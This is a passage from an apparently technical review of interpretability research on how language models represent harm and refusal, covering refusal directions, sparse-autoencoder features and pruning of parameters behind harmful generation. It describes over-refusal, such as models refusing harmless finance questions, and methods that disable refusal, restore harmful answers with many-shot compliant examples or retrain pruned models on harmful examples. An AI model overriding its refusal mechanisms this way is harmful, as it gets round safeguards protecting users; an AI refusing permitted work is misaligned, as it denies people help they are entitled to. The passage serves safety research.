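Most residuals raised the similarity to general harm more than the random directions did. Adding the residual in the middle or later layers usually had the largest effect, and the effect grew with steering strength. At the highest strength, the added vector was 0.6 times as long as the activation, which may be a larger change than ordinary prompts produce.

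Random directions are also a fairly weak control, because a model may respond more to any difference between real prompts than to random noise. A stricter comparison would use directions between harmless topics, such as cooking and gardening, after removing their component along g. If these directions also raised the similarity to general harm, the effect would have little to do with categories of harm.

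That most residuals had a positive effect is informative in itself. The pooled prompts come about evenly from the 11 categories, so g should be close to the average of the category directions. In that case, the residuals at their original lengths nearly cancel out:

Σ r_c = Σ v_c − (Σ v_c · ĝ) ĝ ≈ 11g − 11g = 0

If later layers passed changes on proportionally, the effects of these residuals on general harm would cancel out too, so some would have to be negative. The effects need not cancel if a layer responds to positive hostility signals but ignores negative ones. The mostly positive effects therefore suggest that later layers respond selectively to some of these signals, though a few residuals with strongly negative effects could also balance the rest.

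General harm also emerges gradually across a model's layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) computes a harm direction at each layer and tracks how closely a prompt's activations align with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity for harmful prompts stayed close to zero until about the eighth layer, then rose steadily through the middle layers, usually to at least 0.4 by the end. It did not rise this way for harmless prompts. Models from three other families showed the same pattern.

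Together, these results make it plausible that models represent hate and sexual content partly separately, then combine them into a common judgement of harm. Earlier layers might detect hostility or explicit sex, and later layers might combine these signals with evidence of fraud or violence. If so, how unified harm appears would depend on the layer studied.

A right angle between two directions is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that some findings of orthogonality are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude.

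Interventions provide better evidence. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the usual difference of means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions u and w meet it if, at every layer l studied,

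cos(h_l, u) = cos(h_l after removing w, u)

cos(h_l, w) = cos(h_l after removing u, w)

Here h_l is the activation at layer l, and the removal also applies to the earlier layers. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised violations of this criterion during training and found several directions that nearly met it and could still control refusal. Independent directions can therefore exist, but researchers have to test for independence across layers.

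Park and colleagues did not apply the full criterion, because they added residuals instead of removing them and didn't check whether general harm also affects the residuals. But most of the residuals they added changed general harm in later layers, which the criterion rules out.

This also limits what removing general harm at a single layer can achieve. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) analyses a related case, in which a classifier receives activations from which a concept has been erased. Under certain assumptions, a simple classifier with two possible outputs cannot recover the concept, but one with more outputs sometimes can, indirectly. In a language model, a hate residual left after removing g could similarly restore part of the general harm signal a few layers later.

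## Many kinds of refusal and one common effect

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A chatbot may refuse to give a bomb recipe because the recipe is dangerous, to hum a tune because the chatbot has no voice, and to act on the message "Fix it" because the user hasn't attached anything to fix. If the same direction controls all three refusals, it isn't specific to harm.

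### Eleven sets of requests

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals of eleven sets of prompts in three chat models: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. The sets come from four public benchmarks and cover four reasons to decline:

- **Harm or policy:** hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice (all from SorryBench), plus a mixed set of harmful requests from each of two other benchmarks, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot
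- **Missing abilities:** requests for things the model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, and requests that treat it as a person (both from CoCoNot)
- **Unclear requests:** incomplete requests and indeterminate ones (both from CoCoNot)
- **Over-refusal:** a set from XSTest, the benchmark of safe and unsafe questions with the same alarming words

For each set, Joad and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 harmless ones. They took the activations at the chat template's closing tokens, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

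In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, far lower than expected if all refusals shared a single direction. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap, because directions from different samples of the same set had average similarities of 0.97 or more. A clustering algorithm sorted the eleven directions into two groups, one with the harm and policy sets and the XSTest set, and the other with the four sets of impossible or unclear requests.

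### Where the gaps lie

These low similarities seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions varied less between kinds of harm than harmfulness directions did. Most of the conflict disappears once one separates the pairs of sets by reason for refusal. The averages here come from the similarities that Joad and colleagues published for Gemma:

| Sets compared | Range | Average |
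|---|---|---|
| SorryBench's four sets with each other | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.81 |
| CoCoNot's harmful set with SorryBench's four | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CoCoNot's harmful set with the four impossible or unclear sets | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.64 |
| SorryBench's four sets with the four impossible or unclear sets | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.48 |

The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are the most alike, with a similarity of 0.92. The large differences are mostly between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of requests that are impossible or unclear. Gemma can therefore have similar directions for different kinds of harm even if its directions for different reasons to decline are clearly different.

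Some of the similarity between kinds of harm probably comes from the benchmarks. Ten of the eleven directions used harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, so a direction for a SorryBench set also includes the difference in style between the two benchmarks. The direction for WildGuardMix's own harmful set doesn't include this difference, and its similarities to the directions for the four SorryBench sets are lower, at 0.51 to 0.73. But the benchmarks don't explain the gap between harmful and other requests, because CoCoNot's harmful set is closer to SorryBench's sets than to CoCoNot's other sets.

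Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions merely reflect topics. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas, and every set covered many of them. The researchers then had a language model rewrite prompts to change the reason for declining while keeping the topic. After this change, a direction built from harmful prompts made Gemma cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 refusals, up from 6. Three of the five other rewritings had small effects of the intended kind and two had none, so topic and reason are only partly separable in this test.

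Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts that shared a topic and format. One prompt might ask for a real person's private phone number, and another for the number of somebody who doesn't exist. Each of these had its own answerable counterpart. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of which the researchers had trained further to refuse both kinds of request.

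These figures show the overlap between the two directions at the layer where it was highest. The matching may also have increased the overlap, because a request for an invented person's phone number still looks like an invasion of privacy. Even so, the figures suggest that differences between benchmarks account for part of the wide gaps in Gemma.

The two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable either. Son and colleagues trained a probe on safety refusals, and it classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal and later layers specify the reason.

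### Refusing harmless requests

Joad and colleagues contrasted XSTest's unsafe questions with its safe ones, so the resulting direction concerns harmful requests and does not isolate over-refusal, despite the set's label. This may be why it fell into the safety group. In a separate check, they compared harmless prompts that the model had refused with harmless prompts it had answered. That direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones.

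The researchers compared refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts, which varies the behaviour but not the harm. The resulting direction had a similarity of 0.47 to the usual direction. The two should have been much more alike if the usual direction represented only the decision to refuse. The usual direction apparently also contains a good deal of information about harmfulness, even at the closing tokens.

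*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also found only partial overlap. It studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a legitimate task, such as translating an alarming sentence. The average direction for these refusals had a similarity of 0.41 to the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the direction for mistaken refusals varied with the task. Activations for a refused translation stayed close to those for other translations, so activations in these cases may depend more on the task than on whether the model refuses.

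### Almost any refusal direction makes a model refuse more

Different directions could still have the same effect on behaviour. To test this, Joad and colleagues added each of the eleven directions to a model's activations while it answered 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. They chose the prompts so that the model would normally refuse 50 of each kind.

In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. Even the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. Ten of the eleven directions also raised both rates to at least 85% in Llama and Qwen. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

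Steering did not make the models better at choosing what to refuse. Accuracy under steering was between 47.5% and 53.5%, and a model that refuses everything would score 50% on these prompts. The directions therefore worked much like a single control for how often the model declines.

The high strength makes the directions look more alike than they are, since small differences disappear once a model refuses almost everything. At a strength of 30 instead of 100, Gemma refused 56% to 82% of harmless prompts with the seven directions in the safety group and 38% to 40% with the other four. The lower figures are below the starting point of 50%, which is hard to explain. In a separate table for Llama, the unsteered model refuses only 26% of the harmless prompts. The comparison between directions is therefore more reliable than the comparison with the unsteered model.

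Experiments that remove directions give less uniform results. Models still refuse many impossible or unclear requests after a direction found from harmful requests is removed.

### How a model words its refusal

The directions differed more in how they made a model refuse. Joad and colleagues asked the models how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for impossible requests, the model replied that a text-based AI has no body and cannot steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand and asked for context. With the direction for professional advice, it warned about the law and added that it was not a lawyer.

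The researchers had a language model sort the answers to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason each answer gave. In Gemma, all the refusals under the direction for impossible requests cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those under the direction for incomplete requests called the prompt unclear. Safety or ethics was the most common reason under all seven directions in the safety group. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was also the most common reason under two of the four directions outside that group.

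This analysis had only one heading for safety and ethics, so it could not show whether the direction for hate speech makes a model talk about prejudice and the direction for crime makes it talk about the law. The differences in wording are therefore evidence that models distinguish harm from inability, but not that they distinguish between kinds of harm.

Khindkar and Povarova tested the wording of refusals with more controls. They asked Gemma questions about its own instructions, which it usually declines to answer by describing itself as a language model. They added a direction computed from harmful requests and neutral factual questions to its activations, then counted words and phrases such as "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" in its replies.

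The count rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens at the highest strength, which was twice the average gap between harmful and factual prompts along the direction. With random directions of the same size, the count stayed between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the change was mainly in the wording. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model now declined to give information "that could be used to harm others".

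The test used only ten prompts, but at the highest strength all ten answers contained terms from the list, compared with five without steering. The effect also appeared in a smaller Gemma model, where the count rose from 1.72 to 6.37, although stronger steering soon made that model's text incoherent. Part of the increase may be a shift towards stock phrases, since the list included "I cannot provide", which need not concern harm.

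Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had less effect than the reverse. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. Khindkar and Povarova infer that the harm direction carries both the type of request and the vocabulary of refusal, while the direction for questions about the model carries mainly the type.

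They also set groups of SAE features to the values typical of each kind of refused request while Gemma answered 50 harmless questions. Features from harmful requests caused eight refusals, including one that described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous. Features from questions about the model caused seven refusals, in which Gemma mentioned being a language model. Random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts.

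These experiments show that a direction can affect the stated reason for a refusal separately from the decision to refuse. But Khindkar and Povarova added the whole harm direction, not just the part that distinguishes it from other refusals. They also compared harm with questions about the model, so the results don't show whether models word their refusals differently for hate and fraud.

### A shared core of features

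Joad and colleagues used SAEs to examine why such different directions had similar effects. In Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features at each of three layers by how much more often each feature was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. They made a separate ranking for each of the eleven sets and compared the top 1,000 features from each.

Any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features. The researchers conclude that refusal has a shared core of features and a longer tail of features specific to a style, such as a short "I don't understand", or to a domain, such as legal disclaimers. Each direction would then combine the core with a different part of the tail.

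A simple example shows how this could produce the steering results. Suppose every refusal direction has length 1, with a part of length 0.7 along the core and a part of length 0.71 at right angles to it. If the second parts of two directions are also at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the directions is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

This is in the middle of the typical range for Gemma. Adding either direction at strength 100 moves the activation 70 units along the core. If the model refuses whenever that movement exceeds 50, both directions make it refuse. The second parts can still affect how it words the refusal.

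Further steering experiments support the idea of a core. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten high-ranking features for each set. Adding this average usually increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* describes a similar structure in Llama 3 8B, with one dominant direction for refusal and smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions concern how the user frames a request rather than the kind of harm.

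The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence. Joad and colleagues report that 893 features at layer 20 appear in all eleven lists, but this is impossible, because two of those lists have only 767 features in common. The overlaps also don't match the similarities between the directions. At layer 20, the list for hate speech shares 936 features with the list for requests that treat the model as a person, and only 771 with the list for CoCoNot's harmful set. But the hate speech direction has a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and 0.88 with the direction for the harmful set.

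One possible reason is that the lists are too long. The SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used at this layer has only about 91 active features per token. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active for refused prompts, tied features would fill the rest of each list, and possibly the same ones every time. The lists would then overlap heavily even if the informative features at the top were quite different.

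The names of features are also uncertain. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 name each feature from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 named one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when given prompts about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when given prompts about abilities the model lacks. The feature may represent something more general, or it may respond to several unrelated things. The first name alone would have made it look like a feature for one category of harm.

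### Do individual features match harm categories?

A feature that is active for only one kind of harm would be good evidence of a category inside the model. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from CatQA.

The models refused more than 80% of requests in only seven of CatQA's eleven categories. The researchers left out the other four: privacy violation, malware, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The study therefore cannot show whether privacy, which was distinct from other harms in OLMo, has its own features.

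For each remaining category, Yeo and colleagues selected the 20 features that seemed to contribute most to refusal. All seven categories shared seven of these features in Gemma and ten in Llama. The shared features influenced refusal more than the category-specific ones did, even in the category those features were specific to. Intervening on the specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by about half, much more than intervening on a random set of features 100 times as large did.

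Yeo and colleagues interpret the common features as representing refusal and the others as representing harmful concepts that trigger it. Many of the harm features, including some for violence, legal terms and consequences, were also shared by several categories. Requests for help with a robbery and for a violent threat could therefore activate some of the same features before the model refuses them.

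The method may have favoured such overlap. The researchers first restricted the search to the ten features in each layer most similar to the general refusal direction, which could exclude features specific to fraud or sexual content. Their definitions also cannot distinguish a general concept of harm from refusal, because a feature that responded to every kind of harm would appear in all seven lists and so count as a refusal feature. The study thus supports the idea that different kinds of harm lead to refusal through a shared component, but it does not show how much of that component represents harm.

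In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) compared features with human categories more directly, using CoCoNot's five categories of unsafe requests: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. They assigned a Llama feature to every category in which at least one prompt activated it. Most of the features they had linked to refusal were active for dangerous or sensitive topics, and often for other categories too.

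Three people then labelled 70 features without using those assignments. Forty came from the researchers' search for causes of refusal, and 30 were random features for comparison. The annotators saw a short description of each feature and the five texts that activated it most, then chose any of the five categories or "none". A label counted if at least two annotators agreed on it. These labels matched the activation-based ones with an accuracy of only 13.42%.

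Prakash and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE might produce features closer to human categories. They also cite earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers trained an SAE again on the same data from a different starting point, so the SAE may well be part of the reason for the mismatch. If the features depend so much on chance, their mismatch with human categories is weak evidence about the model.

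The rule for assigning categories may matter even more. Among 23 random features active for at least one category, 15 were active for all five. Under this rule, a feature that responds to commas would receive all five labels, even though a sensible annotator would choose "none". Many of the features linked to refusal seemed to concern punctuation or programming.

The scoring also gave only partial credit for incomplete matches. If the activation-based labels were the correct answers, an annotator who linked a five-category feature to privacy alone would score 20%, even if the feature responded far more strongly to privacy than to anything else. Prakash and colleagues don't report what accuracy random labels would achieve, so it's unclear how poor 13.42% is. A fairer test would assign a category to a feature only if the feature was much more active for that category than for the others and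 for harmless prompts on the same topic.

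## Removing the parameters behind one kind of harmful answer

Parameters are part of the model, unlike SAE features, which come from a separately trained network. If the parameters a model uses to write malware also help it write hate speech, deleting them should reduce both. Orgad and colleagues tested this on the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They measured harmful generation, whereas the probing and steering experiments mostly concerned recognition and refusal.

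### Choosing the parameters

To get harmful answers, the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy answer requests from AdvBench. They then scored every parameter by W × ∂L/∂W, using the loss on those answers. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases, so the score gives an estimate of the loss if W were zero:

L(W = 0) ≈ L − W × ∂L/∂W

Suppose a parameter has the value 0.5 and a gradient of −0.4. Its score is −0.2, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.2. If the loss were measured on a single word that the model gave a probability of 50%, that probability would fall to about 41%. A parameter with the value −0.5 and the same gradient has a score of +0.2, and setting it to zero would raise the probability from 50% to about 61%.

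People usually prune models to make them smaller, and for that they need only the absolute value of the score. Here the sign matters, because the two parameters in the example have opposite effects on the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting parameters with high positive scores makes a model more harmful, and they used such deletion as one way to disable refusal.

To find the parameters to spare, they also scored every parameter on Alpaca instructions, this time ignoring the sign. Four invented parameters illustrate the selection:

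| Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on Alpaca | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Deleted |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.20 | 0.01 | Kept, because it works against the harmful answer |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.25 | Kept, because ordinary answers need it |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Kept, because it hardly matters |

The researchers deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters. Orgad (2026) said in a talk that this usually meant deleting a hundred numbers or fewer from each matrix, which might hold 16 million.

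### How much harmful generation remains

When the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer, deleting the parameters cut Llama's average harm score from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 68% to 64%. Qwen2.5-14B's harm score fell from 0.17 to almost zero, and its trivia accuracy fell from 69% to 65%.

Deleting random parameters of similar size had almost no effect on harmful or ordinary answers. Deleting the next parameters in the ranking reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top ones. When the researchers deleted parameters that help answer trivia questions, trivia accuracy and harmful generation both declined. The effect therefore depends on which parameters are deleted, but the method does not cleanly separate every ability from the rest.

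In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues also remove parameters associated with unsafe behaviour while preserving a model's usefulness, but they identify those parameters without gradients. Because two different methods can do this, the separation is less likely to be an artefact of one score.

The pruned models still produced some harmful answers. On 150 prompts from HEx-PHI, with refusal disabled and the first words of the answer supplied, deleting the parameters reduced Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35. Under the same conditions, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. Llama also regained much of the ability when the prompt contained many invented examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. With 16 such examples, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original scored 0.22.

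### From malware to hate speech

To test transfer between categories, Orgad and colleagues had another language model label the AdvBench requests with HEx-PHI's categories, allowing several labels per request. To see how deleting parameters linked to malware affects hate speech, for example, they would find those parameters using requests that involve malware but not hate. They would then delete them and test the model on HEx-PHI's hate speech prompts, leaving out any that also involve malware. They checked both sets by hand.

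The researchers ran a test only if at least 50 requests remained for finding the parameters, because removing parameters found with fewer requests often damaged the model's general abilities. The matrix of results therefore has gaps. Orgad explained that categories such as privacy and malware overlap so much that few requests belong to only one of them.

In all three models, deleting the parameters for one category reduced harmful answers in every other category tested. For example, in Llama, deleting the malware parameters also reduced adult content, hate speech and answers about physical harm. Malware and pornographic stories have little subject matter in common, so a shared topic is unlikely to explain this. If each category had a fully separate mechanism, deleting the parameters for one would have had almost no effect on the others.

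The results are less informative about how large the shared part is. If there is also a category-specific part, deletion should lower harm scores most in the category it targets. But Qwen2.5-14B's scores fell to about zero in the other categories too, so a larger effect on the targeted category could not have shown up.

According to Orgad, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B answered harmful requests with gibberish, while Qwen2.5-32B remained more coherent and scored slightly higher. Qwen2.5-14B still wrote coherently about ordinary subjects, so pruning had not damaged its language in general. Gibberish is a broader failure than being unable to write malware or hate speech. The shared parameters may help the model respond coherently to harmful requests at all, rather than supply what makes the answers harmful.

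Stronger refusal could also be mistaken for transfer between categories. After deletion, the models often went back to refusing even when the researchers had supplied the start of a compliant answer. The steering experiments suggest that refusal is largely shared across kinds of harm, so a stronger tendency to refuse would lower harm scores in every category. Tests with refusal disabled are therefore better evidence of how deletion affects the ability to generate harmful answers.

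### Comparing the sets of parameters

Orgad and colleagues also compared the parameters selected for different categories. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parameters in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 100 parameters have 20 in common, the index is 20/180, or about 0.11. For two random sets that each contain 0.001% of a model's parameters, the expected index is about 0.000005, so even a small overlap can be far above chance.

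In all three models, the parameter sets for two harm categories overlapped more than the sets for a harm category and TriviaQA. Orgad described considerable overlap between physical harm and malware, and almost none between physical harm and trivia.

Trivia is a fairly easy comparison, though, because the answer to a trivia question is often a name or a date, while an answer to an AdvBench request may be a long set of instructions. Harmless guides, such as those for baking bread and repairing a bicycle, might also share parameters that trivia answers don't use. Excluding parameters that matter for Alpaca reduces this problem, because Alpaca contains many ordinary instructions. A stricter test would compare harmful guides with harmless ones of the same length and format.

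### Recognising harm without being able to produce it

Deleting the parameters for harmful generation left much of the models' ability to recognise and explain harm:

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm score of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
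| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In every row except the last, the researchers supplied the first words of each answer. Without those words, both pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen2.5-14B also refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions about whether a request was harmful. Supplying the first words showed that the models still had much of the underlying ability.

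Orgad and colleagues conclude that recognition and explanation remain largely intact. That fairly describes the results for harmful requests, but it is less accurate for harmless ones. The pruned Llama called 32% of the harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. These requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so the model had become worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that resembled them.

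Removing the parameters for refusal instead gave further evidence that refusal and generation are separate. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the method, and the model then readily wrote harmful answers. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which either ability can be damaged while the other is spared, a double dissociation. Zhao and colleagues had separated recognition from refusal, but in activations rather than parameters.

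Other pairs of abilities were harder to separate. When the researchers removed refusal from Qwen2.5-14B with the more aggressive method, the model gave fluent but absurd reasons why requests were harmful. For example, it said that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. In Llama, the researchers could not remove recognition without also damaging trivia accuracy and coherence.

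The parameter sets for the different abilities hardly overlapped, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. But deleting the parameters for explanation also reduced Llama's harm score to 0.03, mainly because the model's text about harmful subjects became incoherent. Two abilities can therefore depend on each other even if their most important parameters are different.

### Where in the network the parameters lie

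If refusal and harmful generation each depended on a single step, deleting the relevant parameters in a few neighbouring layers should work as well as deleting them throughout the network. Orgad and colleagues found neighbouring layers where this held for refusal in every model: 5 of Llama's 32 layers, 6 of Qwen2.5-14B's 48, and 7 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64.

They found no short range of layers for harmful generation. Llama needed a range of 16 layers, and in the two Qwen models no range covering half the network was enough. So the parameters that several categories share can be few but still spread across much of the model.

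Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the location with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They paired AdvBench requests with harmless versions that differed in only a few words. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced the activations of one component with those from the harmless request. They then measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved towards its prediction for the harmless request:

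IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|

IE is the indirect effect of component M, each P is a set of next-token probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two sets.

In six models with one to seven billion parameters, the effect was mostly positive in the late layers, near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last layer. It came mainly from the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, rather than from attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises mainly in the late MLP blocks.

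Their measure may reflect refusal rather than harmful generation. Suppose a chat model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, with the percentages reversed for the harmless version. The distance between the predictions is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If replacing a component makes both words equally likely, the distance falls from 1.6 to 0.8, so the indirect effect is 0.8. The method would count this component as a cause of harmful generation, even though it was making the model refuse.

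The negative results for the last layer are also hard to reconcile with the method Ganguli and Moraffah describe, which replaces all of a layer's activations. Doing this in the last layer should reproduce the prediction for the harmless request and give the highest possible effect. The actual intervention may have differed from the description, for example by moving activations between layers. Their layer results also average over all the requests, so they provide no evidence on whether malware and hate speech depend on the same components.

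### The effect of alignment training

Harmful generation was easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models with safety training. Orgad and colleagues followed the change through successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, the model in which Pace and colleagues had tracked harm directions. They measured how far deletion could reduce harm scores on AdvBench without costing more than ten percentage points of trivia accuracy:

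| Stage of training | Reduction with the first words supplied | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1% | Not measured |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | Not measured |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, deleting the parameters seemed to reduce harmful answers mainly by making OLMo refuse more. Much of the reduction disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reduction persisted even without refusal.

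The researchers infer that training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates important parts of harmful generation in fewer parameters. They caution that they did not control the training, so something other than preference optimisation could have caused the change. Allowing accuracy to fall by ten percentage points is also lenient for OLMo, whose trivia accuracy was only 33% to 45% before deletion.

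The contrast was similar in Llama, where deletion with the same allowance reduced the harm score by 57.2% in the base model and 94.9% in the chat model. After the researchers disabled refusal in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, deletion reduced the score by only 39.7%.

The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions of 97.2% and 95.1% before any chat training. These models often refused or added warnings, so Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of refusal. That may be part of the explanation, but after midtraining OLMo refused or added warnings about as often and was much harder to prune cleanly.

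The results also depended on model size. Among Qwen chat models, harmful generation could not be separated from ordinary abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. It could be separated at 7 billion, with a considerable loss of those abilities, and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. This trend may continue in today's leading models, but they are much larger and are trained differently.

These comparisons pooled AdvBench's different kinds of harm. They show that training separates harmful answers from ordinary ones, which could happen with one shared mechanism or several specialised ones. Only the tests between categories provide direct evidence about which is the case.

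### Harmless questions about money

If the deleted parameters served only harmful answers, the models should have continued to answer harmless questions on nearby subjects. Orgad and colleagues tested this with harmless questions about personal finance, modelled on examples from HEx-PHI's category for financial advice:

| Model | Long answers before | Long answers after | Refusals before | Refusals after | Apologies after |
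|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.9% |

After the deletion, Llama mostly stopped answering. The Qwen models often apologised and then answered anyway, though none of them had apologised before. Their text also became slightly less coherent.

These questions were harmless, and the original models had almost never refused them, but they resembled questions that companies train models to refuse. Orgad suspects that this refusal training concentrates harmful generation in so few parameters. If so, the shared mechanism depends on what a company trained the model to refuse and anything similar, and only indirectly on how much harm an answer could do.

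Usage policies would then influence the model's internals even if the model doesn't divide harm by the policies' headings. A company whose policy restricts fraud, pornography and financial advice could train the model to refuse all three, and the model might then treat them as one group. HEx-PHI includes financial advice because OpenAI's 2023 list restricted it, but AdvBench, which supplied the answers used to choose the parameters, consists of more plainly harmful requests.

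The financial questions alone cannot establish this explanation, because a general concept of harm with a vague boundary would also affect harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A better test would use harmful requests that models were never trained to refuse. If the models could still answer these requests after deletion, that would support the training explanation, whereas a sharp decline in those answers would support a broader concept of harm. HEx-PHI is poorly suited to this test because it leaves out several restricted uses that models readily helped with.

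### From "unified" to "shared"

Two conference versions of the paper make a stronger claim than the revised version. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* attribute harmful generation to a compact set of parameters that are "general across harm types". The revised version drops "unified" from its title and describes a mechanism shared across harm types. In its abstract, Orgad and colleagues state that removing parameters found using one category also reduces harmful answers in others, which indicates that the categories share components.

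They also changed their claim about emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on narrow bad examples. The earlier abstracts explain it by the concentration of harmful abilities in few parameters, while the later one reports only that a sparse set of parameters contributes to it.

The revised wording fits the evidence better, because pruning shows that parameters are necessary, not sufficient. A printer and a washing machine on the same fuse will both stop if someone removes the fuse, even though they are different machines. Writing malware and writing hate speech could likewise depend on a few shared parameters but otherwise use quite different parts of the network.

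Retraining provides some evidence that much of a model's knowledge of harmful subjects survives pruning. After Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, the models recovered part of their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about malware, weapons and fraud from scratch, so the pruned models must have kept most of that knowledge. The recovery was incomplete. When asked to develop a tool for fake business reviews after the same training, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave little more than a name and a short description.

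## Training on one kind of harm that changes behaviour on others

Experiments have found that further training a model to behave badly in one category of harm can change its behaviour in others, and that safety training can spread in the same way. This is evidence against each category having its own mechanism inside the model, since safety training on harassment would then have no effect on how the model handles weapons. The effects spread unevenly, however, and don't follow the categories in usage policies.

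### From insecure code to general malice

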